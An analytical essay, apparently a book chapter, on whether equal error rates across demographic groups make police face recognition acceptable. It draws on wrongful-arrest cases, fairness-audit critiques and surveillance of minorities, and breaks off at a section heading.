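Few people in a crowd know the name of a woman they see there, and fewer will remember next week that she was there. Face recognition can remove that anonymity, and more accurate systems remove it more thoroughly. Big Brother Watch told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that live recognition would remain "too great a risk to civil liberties" even if its accuracy improved (quoted in Aradau and Blanke, *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*).

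Police can reply that the system deletes unlisted people's templates and blurs their faces. A perfect system would be even less intrusive, because it would never alert an officer to an unlisted passer-by. This addresses how the system treats her today, but it is less reassuring about the future, because police could use the same cameras to keep the templates or to look for different people.

People who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest, a union meeting or a mosque. *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) points out that police in Baltimore used face recognition to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death in 2015. In 2019 Moscow police, apparently using face recognition, correctly identified Nikolay Glukhin as the man who had carried a cardboard figure of a detained activist on the metro, and a court fined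 him.

There is less evidence of how many people such cases deter. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38 per cent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live recognition, but people don't always do what they tell a survey. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed mass internet surveillance in 2013. That is evidence of changed behaviour, but people may respond differently when deciding whether to go on a march.

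A camera that spots a man who plans to attack a march protects the marchers' freedom to assemble. Police could also help protect that freedom by promising not to use the cameras at peaceful protests. But a woman deciding whether to march has to trust that promise, and equal error rates give her no reason to.

### Who becomes easy to find

The argument from power is about who becomes easy to find, who can find them and what they can do about it. Hassein, a Black software developer and organiser in Brooklyn, sympathises with campaigns against biased software but doubts that Black people would benefit from systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people" when the police control them. He cites Georgetown University researchers who found that half of American adults, more than 100 million people, were in a police face recognition database. He would rather ban police from using the technology,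 or distribute glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras.

Hassein also suggests that Black people gain "some temporary advantages" from being hard for the software to recognise. That is plausible for face detection, which sometimes misses dark-skinned faces. Face matching tends instead to produce false matches. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software found nearly every Black volunteer in the database, but its false matches fell mainly on Black and Asian people. Leaving that software uncorrected would hide almost nobody and expose other Black people to false suspicion. Hassein's argument for keeping face recognition away from the police is good, but these advantages are a poor reason to leave its errors alone.

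He regards the police's mission as inherently racist. A reader who disagrees can still accept that accuracy increases the power of whoever controls the watchlist. If a government is persecuting a minority, people in that minority are safer with cameras that often fail.

The best reply is that police in a democracy answer to courts and voters, and that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are often victims of crime themselves. A woman whose violent former partner is wanted by the courts has good reason to hope that a camera recognises him. This reply depends on the people under surveillance having some control over it. A man whom the system misidentifies can show his passport, but someone who is correctly matched to an out-of-date warrant, or to a list he should never have been on, needs an official with the time and authority to correct the record. Narayanan observes that companies and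 governments resist providing appeals and explanations more than they resist fixing statistical disparities, partly because appeals need staff and automation was supposed to save money.

### A fingerprint taken in Dresden

People can also give a correct match more weight than they should. *There is an elephant in the room* (Valdivia, Corbera-Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz, 2021) describes the case of a Kurdish man from Iraq who sought asylum in the UK. He said someone had killed a member of his family and set fire to his house, and that he had left Iraq in December 2017. A search of Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, suggested he had given his fingerprints in Dresden in March 2016. He denied being that person. The first judge looked at the photograph on the record, decided it was him and found that the record undermined his entire account. An appeal tribunal upheld the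 refusal of his asylum claim in 2019, though there were other discrepancies in his story too.

If the match was right, the man was wrong or lying about when he left Iraq, and a judge would have had a better basis for deciding by knowing this. But a fingerprint shows only where he was on one day, not whether somebody burned down his house or would harm him if he went back. If the tribunal inferred too much from a correct match, testing the fingerprint software would not reveal the mistake.

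Valdivia and colleagues also claim to prove that biometric systems will always be biased. Equal error rates and equal precision are already known to conflict, and their proof adds the requirement that the system match the same share of people in each group. The mathematics is sound, but when base rates differ, even a perfect system would match unequal shares, and it would be odd to call that bias. They also tested software that recognises people by the veins in their fingers, but only about six of the 60 people in their data were not European, too few for a useful comparison by race.

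Valdivia and colleagues' political argument doesn't depend on the proof. They hold that the purpose of a border is to discriminate, so a fairer biometric system there will only "legitimise denials of asylum". People who think states may control who enters will disagree and want the checks to be accurate. The asylum case is also weak evidence that fairness research lends authority to such decisions. Valdivia and colleagues complain that officials and judges never examine the systems' error rates, and the judges seem to have trusted the match without any assurance that the software was fair.

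### Whether to automate at all

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, argue that we should ask whether it is morally justifiable to automate a decision at all before asking whether the automation is fair. They write that arguing over how an unjust institution distributes its burdens is at best a waste of time and at worst makes the institution look more legitimate. They give the example of face analysis, where narrowing the racial gap in error rates does not address people's fear that the technology will be used for oppression.

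A decision can be arbitrary in two ways. The decision-maker may be inconsistent, so that people in the same position get different results, or may consistently apply a rule without a good reason for it, like a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the athletes' shoes. Automation is good at reducing inconsistency. Software that recognised shoe colours perfectly would give the coach the same team every time, with equal error rates for every group, but it would still choose runners by something unrelated to their speed. Behaviour classifiers that use contested labels, such as loitering, can have the same fault.

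Automation can also prevent people from raising facts that the designers overlooked. In one American case, an assessor filled in a form that software would use to decide whether someone qualified for a carer paid by the state. The assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The entry was true, but any program that relied on it would assess the person's needs incorrectly. A caseworker with some discretion could have noticed the omission immediately.

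Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) similarly distinguishes legitimacy, which is about whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which is about how it uses that power. They complain that researchers often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or with other virtues such as accuracy. Stone's summary of the paper names three better candidates from political philosophy: consent, public reason and democratic authorisation.

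Consent is a poor basis for street surveillance, because a woman who has to cross the high street to get to work has not agreed to a scan just by walking past a sign. Public reason requires a justification that people with different values could all accept. Searching for a kidnapped child meets that standard more easily than searching for everyone who has missed a court date. Democratic authorisation would mean elected representatives openly approving the power instead of leaving it to police policy.

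Defenders of parity can answer that legislators may take years to decide whether a system is legitimate, while its errors harm people now. Roughly equal error rates may also be one condition of legitimate use, because a police force could hardly justify a system to Black residents if it wrongly flagged them ten times as often as their white neighbours. If a parliament approved a system after an open debate, the objection would be much weaker, although a minority that bore most of the burden could still object.

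Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, a project that Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged migrants too often, so the developers reweighted its training data. The city's Participation Council, which represents benefit claimants, rejected the premise that an algorithm should pick out people asking for help as possible fraudsters. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others and did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. The council's objection would still have applied if the model had been fair and had outperformed caseworkers. Claimants also had recent reasons for distrust because, as Narayanan recalls, an earlier Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud had caused a scandal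 that brought down the government.

### A fair way to turn people into food

In *A Mulching Proposal*, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) argue against fairness audits through satire. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into a nutritious slurry. Its algorithm identifies people over 60 with few social connections, and drones collect them. The researchers audit the algorithm for bias and find that it selects white men far more often than anyone else. The engineers respond by collecting data on 3,000 more people, mostly from the other groups, and retraining the algorithm. The table shows the share of people the algorithm selects in some of the groups.

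| Group | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American men | 26.9% | 46.9% |
| African-American women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Native American trans women | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The first four rows leave out transgender people, whom the paper counts separately. The audit makes nobody safer, because white men are as likely as before to be turned into slurry and everyone else's risk rises to about the same level. The figures show how many people in each group the algorithm selects, not its error rates, but equal error rates would be no more reassuring.

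The company also allows appeals. The drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives who complain within 30 days can have another old person at a discount. The company treats warning signs as consent. Keyes and colleagues then imagine a critic who points out that this approach ignores "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

The satire shows that a system can pass a fairness audit and still be monstrous, but it doesn't show that face recognition resembles the slurry factory, because a camera can do good, such as finding a kidnapped child. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a later satire, adds a model that each society can adjust to its own values, so that it mulches the elderly in one place and women or immigrants in another. This is also a warning that a majority can democratically authorise something indefensible.

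Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that if a system's goal is unjust, fairness may ensure only that people are equally subject to it. For example, a lender could distribute high-risk loans evenly between groups, and Uber could give drivers from every group the same chance of earning low wages. They want to help people resist such systems from outside, as residents did when they reported false road closures to the navigation app Waze to keep traffic off their streets. Glasses that defeat face recognition would be a similar form of resistance, but they would also help someone wanted for murder avoid being identified.

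### From bad actors to bad algorithms

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) traces the weaknesses of fairness work to American discrimination law. The legal scholar Alan Freeman argued in 1978 that the US Supreme Court treated discrimination as misconduct by particular people. Victims had to isolate the harm that an identifiable culprit had caused, and the law did not address the wider conditions that kept them at a disadvantage. Hoffmann thinks engineers make the same mistake when they look for a faulty dataset or algorithm, replacing "bad actors" with "bad algorithms". A supplier of police face recognition might retrain its software and consider the problem solved, although past arrests would still influence who was on the watchlist.

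Hoffmann also criticises considering one characteristic at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost discrimination cases because courts compared them with Black men or with white women, and so missed the disadvantages of being both Black and female. Hoffmann further objects that discrimination law concentrates on a limited set of goods, such as rights, opportunities and resources. In Hoffmann's view, none of this addresses the "hierarchical logic" that advantages some groups and disadvantages others.

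Testers can deal with Crenshaw's problem by reporting results for combined groups. The National Physical Laboratory did this, which is how the public learned of the 9.9 per cent false positive rate for Black women. Looking for a specific fault is also useful because somebody can fix it this year, whereas it is hard to say who could fix a hierarchical logic. Hoffmann's criticism applies best to engineers and officials who fix the fault and then stop looking.

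### A face as 512 numbers

Da Hora (2026) argues in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* that the harm begins before the software compares two faces. A surveillance image may contain about two million pixel values. The software finds a face in the image, marks five points on it and moves it into a standard position in a picture of 12,544 pixels. It then converts that picture into a template, which is a vector of 512 numbers. Whether two images show the same person becomes a question of whether their templates are "close enough".

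Da Hora calls this "computational epistemicide", extending the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro's work on denying Black people authority as knowers. People recognise each other through memory and context, but an institution that relies on a face vector treats it as the authority on who somebody is. Robert Williams, whom police in Detroit arrested after a false match, told an officer that he was not the man in the picture. According to da Hora, the officer answered, "The computer says it's you." She thinks that equal error rates would leave this authority intact, and wants to abolish the use of face vectors to decide people's rights and access to services.

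Da Hora's argument is hard to confine to surveillance. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner also turns a face into a vector, and few owners feel wronged. The important differences from surveillance are who holds the vector, what happens after a match and whether the person can refuse. Da Hora partly accepts this when she writes that identification itself is not the wrong, and that the stakes are unequal. But if the harm depends on the stakes and on how much an institution relies on the vector, a rule requiring officers to take a person's denial seriously and find other evidence would reduce it.

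Da Hora concedes that face recognition can help find missing children and violent criminals, but objects that police use exceptional cases to justify a permanent system that scans whole populations. This is a good objection to routine deployments like London's, with nearly 17,000 images on the watchlist, but a much weaker one to a two-day search for one abducted child. A force could restrict its list to missing children and people wanted for serious violence. It would still scan everybody, but far fewer people would have reason to fear a correct match.

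Her alternatives are credentials that people hold themselves and communities that vouch for their members. Both would help somebody who wants to prove who she is, but neither would help find a man in hiding or a child too young to give a name. Police could make a stronger case by counting the people they would not otherwise have found in time, instead of all arrests.

Even finding missing people can do harm. A woman may have left home to escape a violent husband, and he may have reported her missing. A face recognition system that makes no mistakes would still identify her. Officers can check that she is safe without telling him where she is, so her safety depends on their discretion.

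### Does work on parity entrench surveillance?

The mulching satire shows that parity is insufficient, but some critics make the stronger claim that pursuing parity entrenches surveillance. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called work on bias a "seductive diversion" in the title of a 2018 essay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite them in explaining how complaints about bias can backfire. Campaigners who think a system is illegitimate often attack its unequal results because that argument is easier to make. Companies then equalise the results, which is relatively easy, and keep using the system.

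Aradau and Blanke explain why errors have become a weak basis for opposition. In the nineteenth century, too many errors could discredit a method. Francis Galton attacked Alphonse Bertillon's system for identifying criminals by body measurements partly because he expected it to produce too many false identifications, and fingerprints eventually replaced it. Machine learning developers now use errors to improve their models, so a critic who finds one may be helping them. Police forces could also describe their use of face recognition as a trial, where people expect some errors. The Information Commissioner's Office complained that South Wales Police, after more than 50 deployments, had not made clear when its pilot might end.

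There is good evidence that criticism of bias led companies and researchers to collect more faces. The AI Now Institute describes researchers building larger and more diverse datasets after audits found lower accuracy for darker-skinned women. Tucker's *Diversity in Faces* (2019) reports that IBM released a dataset of that name in January 2019 in response to research on bias. MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition* quotes the campaigner Malkia Cyril, who objected that nobody should make such an invasive system easier to use against people of colour. Google wanted the images for unlocking phones, so its collection of them shows that fairness work can intrude on privacy but does not show that it increased police surveillance.

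It is harder to establish whether fairness work makes surveillance more respectable. Narayanan finds some support for this in recruitment, where companies selling applicant-screening software have publicised their bias audits but avoided tests of whether the software can identify good employees. But he also writes that it is "hard to test empirically" whether small improvements prevent deeper reform.

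Some evidence suggests the opposite. Amazon scrapped a program that screened job applications after finding it was biased against women. IBM stopped developing face recognition in 2020, about a year and a half after releasing its dataset, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. Both companies acted during the Black Lives Matter protests, after years of criticism focused on racial bias. Aradau and Blanke mention these decisions but stress that the biggest suppliers of face recognition took no part.

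Evidence from British policing supports both sides. Essex Police paused its cameras after a study found a racial disparity, which would not have happened if nobody had measured one. When it started again, it cited testing and adjustments, much as the critics would predict. But British police nearly doubled the number of faces they scanned in a year while the argument about bias continued. In 2024 police chiefs returned to a threshold they knew was more biased, because it produced more leads. They evidently did not need equal error rates to keep using the software.

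Researchers could test part of the strong claim with a survey experiment. They could describe the same camera scheme to two sets of people, tell only one set that the scheme's error rates are equal across demographic groups, and ask both whether police should expand it. They could also compare cities that required bias audits with similar cities that didn't, and count later deployments, new uses and bans. If surveillance usually expanded more in the cities with audits, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

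## Why might equal error rates still be required?

Such studies would take years, and police are using face recognition in the meantime. Its mistakes affect individual people, and two cases, one American and one English, are unusually well documented.

### A fake licence in New Jersey

On 26 January 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, went to a hotel where a man had allegedly shoplifted goods worth $39. The man gave them a fake Tennessee driving licence, then fled in a car, hitting a police car and almost hitting an officer. Witnesses said the photograph on the licence showed the man they had seen, so the police had a picture of their suspect.

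Wessler, Reisman and colleagues (2024), in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, trace what happened to that picture. They supported the man police arrested, but they rely largely on the officers' own emails and testimony. An officer photographed the licence, pasted the image into a flyer and emailed it to other agencies. An investigator in New York State extracted the picture, resized it and altered it "a little to get the pixels clear". By then it was blurry, with heavy shadows on the face and a mark across the forehead. The software returned an old arrest photograph of Nijeer Parks, a Black carpenter who lived 30 miles from the hotel. The similarity score was 594 out of 1,000, which the investigator later conceded was "not a very high number".

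The Woodbridge detective replied "that's him" half an hour after receiving the result. An officer who had met the suspect was told that the software had found a match, looked at one photograph of Parks and agreed that it was him. The search request form carried a warning in capital letters that a result was not grounds for an arrest. The officers nevertheless told a judge they had a "high profile comparison", a term they seem to have invented, and did not mention face recognition in one of their two warrant applications. They also had fingerprints and objects likely to carry the suspect's DNA, but did not wait for the test results.

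Parks went to the police station to clear his name, and officers arrested him there. He spent ten days in jail according to the brief, or 11 according to CNN (2021). At the time of the crime he was at a Western Union office 30 miles away, sending money to his fiancée, and he had a photograph of the receipt's tracking number. The case against him ended in November 2019 for lack of evidence, after he spent about $5,000 on his defence, according to The New York Times' *Another Arrest, and Jail Time, Due to a Bad Facial Recognition Match* (2020). He told CNN that seeing police still left him "automatically shaken up".

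### A burglary in Milton Keynes

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, was working at home in Southampton in January 2026 when police came to his door and handcuffed him. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Cognitec's facial recognition software had matched him with a man in CCTV footage.

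Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. Police held him for almost ten hours and released him at two in the morning. By his account, the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, though both men had curly hair. He said the officers who came to interview him knew he wasn't the suspect once they compared the footage with his picture.

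His photograph was in the national database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out when he was a student in Portsmouth. They released him without further action. Police have now photographed him again, and he fears the new picture will lead to more false matches. He also has to explain his arrests when he needs security clearance to work for government clients.

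### What would have prevented the arrests

The National Physical Laboratory's figures give a rough idea of how much unequal error rates might have contributed to Choudhury's arrest. If Cognitec's false positive rate had been as low for Asian volunteers as for white ones, 99 per cent of the false matches in searches for Asian volunteers would not have occurred at a threshold of 0.80, 87 per cent at 0.75 and 73 per cent at 0.70. With no threshold the figure is zero, because the software returns somebody in every search. The police have not said which setting they use, and the national database has a different ethnic mix from the laboratory's. Nobody can say much more about a single case than Thames Valley Police did when they admitted to Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software.

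Better checks would have prevented the wrongful arrest regardless of the software. The force says it relied on its officers' own visual assessment, which is a poor defence if the two men looked as different as Choudhury says. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his solicitor, Gould (2026), argues that the officers saw "the generic, not the individual" and that nobody seems to have allowed for the photograph being more than four years old. Deleting the photograph after Choudhury's first arrest would also have prevented the second, because the software cannot return someone who is not in the database.

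Poor police checks explain even more of what happened to Parks. Nobody has published error rates by race for that software on such degraded images. Reisman, a lawyer with the New Jersey branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists evidence the police could have examined, including a receipt left in the suspect's car and a shoe he lost while running away. Officers who treated a weak lead as proof would have endangered a white man with the same match score just as much.

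By Reisman's count, American police had wrongly arrested at least seven people because of false matches, and all seven were Black. These cases alone do not show that the software was biased. If error rates were equal, the chance that all seven would be Black would be under 1 per cent if half of the people police searched for were Black, but 21 per cent if four in five were. The share may have been high, because three of the arrests were in Detroit, where most residents are Black.

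A wrongful arrest of this kind requires a photograph on file, a false match and a failed check. If members of one group are twice as likely as others to experience each of these, and the chances multiply, their overall risk is eight times as high. Equal false match rates would reduce that to four times. This would have halved the relative risk for people like Parks and Choudhury, though it would not have guaranteed that either of them avoided arrest.

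### Leaving a known disparity in place

Suppose two cities of the same size each have ten wrongful arrests a year because of face recognition. In one city, the arrests are spread evenly across the population. In the other, eight of the ten people wrongly arrested belong to a minority that makes up a fifth of residents, so members of the minority are 16 times as likely to be wrongly arrested as anyone else. The total harm is the same in both cities, but members of that minority have an additional complaint, because they suffer most of the harm from a system that is supposed to benefit everybody.

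This complaint is stronger once the police know about the disparity. Failing to test the software may be careless, but a force that knows the results and could cheaply improve them is choosing to let one group bear the extra risk. Liberty, responding to Choudhury's arrest, pointed out that police had lobbied to keep using systems they knew to be biased. In December 2025, the month before the arrest, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners had said that the absence of any known victim was "more by luck than design". An officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise the matter for "wider organisational learning", because face recognition was already under review.

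Someone who wants the police to stop using face recognition altogether can also object to unequal error rates. Police can reply that a stricter threshold might let burglars escape, including some who would go on to rob people in the same minority. How serious the wrong is therefore depends on what would be lost by correcting it. If new software can remove the disparity without missing more suspects, as Idemia's did in the laboratory, the police have little excuse for keeping the old program.

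### What the figures have led people to do

A person whom a system misidentifies usually cannot tell whether it is biased or simply inaccurate for everyone. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, observes that consumers need information about other people's experiences to distinguish the two. Error rates by group provide that information and can show that one person's misidentification fits a pattern.

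Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false face recognition match and later paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement also changed how the police use the technology. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) justifies the new rules partly by Black people's greater risk of misidentification. The rules are meant to stop officers from obtaining a warrant because of an unsubstantiated match, which would protect people of every race, but they do not require equal error rates. Measuring a disparity in error rates can therefore be useful even when the remedy does not equalise them.

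Individual lawsuits are a less dependable way to bring about change. Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A judge called her arrest and time in jail "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her case against the officer, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports. South Wales Police settled with a man they had held for about 13 hours. According to One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, his solicitor asked to see the image of the suspect and knew immediately it was somebody else.

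Xiang describes moratoria on police use as the main policy response to bias in face recognition. Places that have banned official use include Oakland; Somerville, Massachusetts; and King County, Washington. It is hard to tell how much audits contributed to these decisions, because campaigners also objected to mass surveillance. When San Francisco adopted its ban in 2019, its supervisors cited racial injustice and the threat of continuous government monitoring.

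Audits may also not be the only reason IBM withdrew from face recognition. Xiang attributes the withdrawal partly to the controversy over *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset IBM had built to reduce bias, because IBM had used people's Flickr photographs without asking them. Essex Police's pause is better evidence that audits can lead an organisation to halt a system, since the force cited the Cambridge study. But a single error can also stop a system. In August 2026, Sainsbury's halted face recognition at a London supermarket after staff wrongly accused a shopper, despite the system's claimed accuracy of 99.98 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* (2026).

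### Officers without the software

Without face recognition, police would still have to identify suspects, and people also make more mistakes about some groups than others. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, argues in Upworthy Science's *Facial Recognition Can Reduce Racial Profiling and False Arrests* that biometrics, if properly used, could reduce the searches and arrests of innocent people that now result from officers' suspicions.

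People generally find it harder to recognise faces of other races. Growing up among people of different races helps, but Xiang cites research suggesting that contact after the age of 12 makes little difference. She also cites a 2011 study by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, in which algorithms developed in Western countries did better with Caucasian faces and algorithms developed in East Asia did better with East Asian ones. People tested in the study also did better with faces of their own race, but their accuracy varied less with the race of the face than the algorithms' did.

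Software has become much better since then. In a 2018 comparison led by Phillips, the best algorithm was about as accurate as trained forensic examiners and far more accurate than students. The comparison did not measure differences by race, so it does not show that replacing people with software would make errors more equal.

Police use software and human judgement together, which can combine their weaknesses. Research cited by Wessler and colleagues found that people choosing from the software's candidate lists were wrong about half the time. The software picks out strangers who look like the suspect, and an officer who is poor at telling people of the suspect's race apart then has to notice the differences. Witnesses have the same difficulty. In three Detroit cases, police put the person the software had returned into a photo line-up, and each time the witness picked that person. The software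 had already selected the face for its resemblance to the suspect, so the witness's choice was not the independent confirmation it seemed to be.

Comparing software with officers also complicates the demand for equal rates. Suppose officers working alone wrongly identify 4 per cent of innocent people in group A and 2 per cent in group B, and software reduces those rates to 1 and 0.1 per cent. The ratio between the groups rises from two to ten, although the risk per search falls for everybody. A strict parity rule would require the police to reject the safer method.

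But software also makes searches easier, so police may run more of them. If they ran 1,000 searches for each group instead of 100, false identifications would rise from four to ten in group A and fall from two to one in group B. Software can also search a wider area than witnesses or local officers could. Nobody investigating the burglary in Milton Keynes would have considered a software engineer in Southampton if his face had not been in the database.

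### Unseen and mis-seen

Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, argues that people's wish to be "unseen" conflicts with their wish not to be "mis-seen". Being unseen means that nobody collects images of their faces, while being mis-seen means that a system fails to recognise them, mistakes them for somebody else or misjudges their behaviour. Reducing these mistakes usually requires a large and varied collection of photographs, so protecting people from being seen can make them more likely to be mis-seen. Police can still use the software on members of a group left out of the training data, and Xiang gives Parks as an example.

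Xiang's argument also covers harms much smaller than an arrest. She imagines a woman from a minority group whose phone doesn't recognise her in the morning. The fare gate and a café's payment system don't recognise her either, and a security guard suspects that she doesn't work in her own office. When she stays late, the lights go out because the sensors don't detect her. Most of these failures would give her no grounds to sue, but together they make her a second-class citizen. Xiang therefore proposes a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen, which individuals could enforce in court or a government agency could enforce through audits.

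One response to the fear of surveillance is to distinguish training data from reference sets. A photograph used in training helps the software learn to tell faces apart, whereas one in a reference set, such as a watchlist, lets the software find that particular person. Someone could contribute a picture for training without becoming easier to track. But the picture would make the software better at recognising people who look like them, including those on a police watchlist. If the contributor distrusts the police, keeping their own picture off the watchlist answers only part of their objection.

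Xiang accepts that a ban would resolve the conflict for law enforcement, because police who do not use face recognition cannot identify or misidentify anyone with it. Her case for a right against errors is stronger for phones and doors, and for cars that have to detect pedestrians, because few people would want to ban them and a pedestrian cannot choose whether a passing car detects her.

### Collecting faces and recording race

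*Diversity in Faces* shows how an attempt to reduce bias can create other problems. IBM's researchers had no record of each person's race, so they used skin colour and measurements of the head and face as substitutes. Xiang warns that others could misuse such measurements, as physiognomists did. FairFace's developers paid online workers to guess the race, gender and age of people in another collection of pictures, and discarded those on which the workers disagreed. That could easily exclude people of mixed race, so testers would know less about them.

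Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare ways of obtaining this demographic information. Asking people gives the most accurate answers and gives them the most control, but many don't answer. Paid labellers can guess the missing answers, and software can guess on a much larger scale, often without anyone knowing. The resulting records can also cause harm. Governments have used personal data to detain and deport people, sometimes by inferring their immigration status from their language or contacts. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that collecting data for fairness could itself extend surveillance, but they do not reject it in every case. When American authorities failed to record the race of many Covid patients, they obscured how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities.

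These drawbacks depend on whether the data are used to test a system or to train it. The National Physical Laboratory found Cognitec's disparities by testing with 401 volunteers. Training a recognition system can take millions of photographs, and people are far less likely to have given informed consent on that scale. In *Facial recognition*, Gikay opposes a ban and instead proposes a law requiring developers to train their software on a minimum range of communities. That would encourage them to collect more faces, whereas a duty to test would need only a few hundred volunteers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which summarises Xiang's proposals, mentions paying people for selfies, but these look too staged to substitute well for everyday photographs. Artificial faces reduce the need for real ones, but developers usually create them from pictures of real people.

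### Equality by making things worse

Police could equalise Cognitec's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80 by raising the white rate to the Black rate of 5.5 per cent. About 55 more in every thousand searches for white people who are not in the database would then return a stranger and put that innocent person at risk, and no Black person would be safer. Philosophers call this levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many methods for making machine learning fair do this by default.

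Levelling down could still have a political benefit. US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that officials are less likely to govern arbitrarily if they have to impose on everyone what they would impose on a minority. If white people had been falsely matched as often as Black people, police chiefs might have replaced Cognitec's software sooner. But a police force would wrong innocent people if it deliberately exposed them to arrest to create that pressure.

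Raising the threshold, by contrast, helps some people but makes things worse for others. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 prevented about nine in ten of Cognitec's false matches for Black volunteers, but the software then missed more people in every ethnic group. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A requirement to reduce the highest error rates wherever the drawbacks are reasonable would permit this change and rule out the random matches. It is more defensible than strict equality, although police and the public would still disagree about which drawbacks are reasonable.

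Good test results can also make a system easier to sell. Gerchick and Cagle (2024), in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, complain that suppliers advertise their test scores to government agencies and that legislators have tried to set pass marks. One algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a true positive rate above 98 per cent in some US government tests. In others, it produced more than three times as many false positives for Black men as for white men at various thresholds. It would have passed under a rule based only on the true positive rate. A rule requiring equal error rates would have exposed the disparity, but any supplier that passed could then advertise its system as fair. Regulators could require suppliers to publish their results without issuing a certificate, which would at least keep the results from looking like official approval to use the system.

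### A condition of use without a reason for use

Gerchick and Cagle belong to the ACLU, which supports a federal moratorium on the use of face recognition by police and immigration officers. The ACLU also negotiated Detroit's rules, which it recommends to police forces that "insist upon using" the technology. These positions are consistent for someone who thinks that the best choice is no face recognition, the next best is a system with equal error rates and strict checks, and the worst is a biased one. On that ranking, police should not use face recognition, but if they do, they should make its error rates equal.

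Requiring a surveillance system to have equal error rates if it is used gives nobody a reason to use it. James Forrester gave an example with the same logic in 1984. If Smith is going to murder Jones, he ought to do it gently, but it does not follow that he ought to murder Jones. Supporters of face recognition can accept the requirement too, because they disagree with the ACLU only about whether a fair system would be better than none. Xiang (2024) treats the decision about when to use AI at all as separate from making its outputs fairer, and gives police moratoria as an example.

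Calling parity necessary is a stronger claim, because it means that no system without parity may ever be used. That rule is too strict for some good uses. Suppose a camera on a beach detects 95 per cent of drowning swimmers with light skin and 90 per cent of those with dark skin, while lifeguards without the camera notice 70 per cent of each group. Switching the camera off until its rates are equal would let more people in both groups drown. The operator should keep it running, tell the lifeguards that it is more likely to miss swimmers with dark skin, and improve it as soon as possible. Police use of face recognition is harder to defend this way, because each additional false match leaves an innocent person worse off than if the police had never run the search.

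### When even the condition fails

Forrester's example works because a gentle murder is less bad than a cruel one, but equal error rates do not always make a bad system less bad. Suppose a government wants to detain everyone from an ethnic minority, and its cameras recognise 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the minority pass the cameras, the police detain 1,500 people. Improving the software to recognise 90 per cent of the women would equalise the true positive rates and send another 300 women to prison. Lowering the men's rate to 60 per cent instead would also equalise the rates and would spare 300 men, but the benefit would come from detaining fewer people rather than from equality. Then lowering the women's rate to 30 per cent would spare another 300 people, even though the rates would be unequal again.

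Reducing false positives would spare people outside the minority whom the police would otherwise detain by mistake, and their suffering matters. But it would also save officers time, which they could spend looking for more members of the minority. An engineer who has the choice should refuse to work on the system.

Parity between the minority and everybody else could not be measured, because the system is meant to detect membership of the minority. Every member has that property and nobody else does, so there is no false positive rate for the minority and no true positive rate for the rest of the population.

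Real systems closely resemble this example. The Conversation's *Large scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society* describes China's use of face recognition to suppress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Xiang cites a report that the Chinese company Huawei tested software that could recognise Uyghurs and alert the police.

A government may use the same cameras to look for dissidents and missing children. If the software were less likely to find children from one ethnic group, their parents could reasonably demand that it find them as often as other children. But the same improvement would help the police find that group's dissidents. The government could meet the parents' demand more safely if it first removed the dissidents from the watchlist.

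## Do courts and legislators treat equal accuracy as enough?

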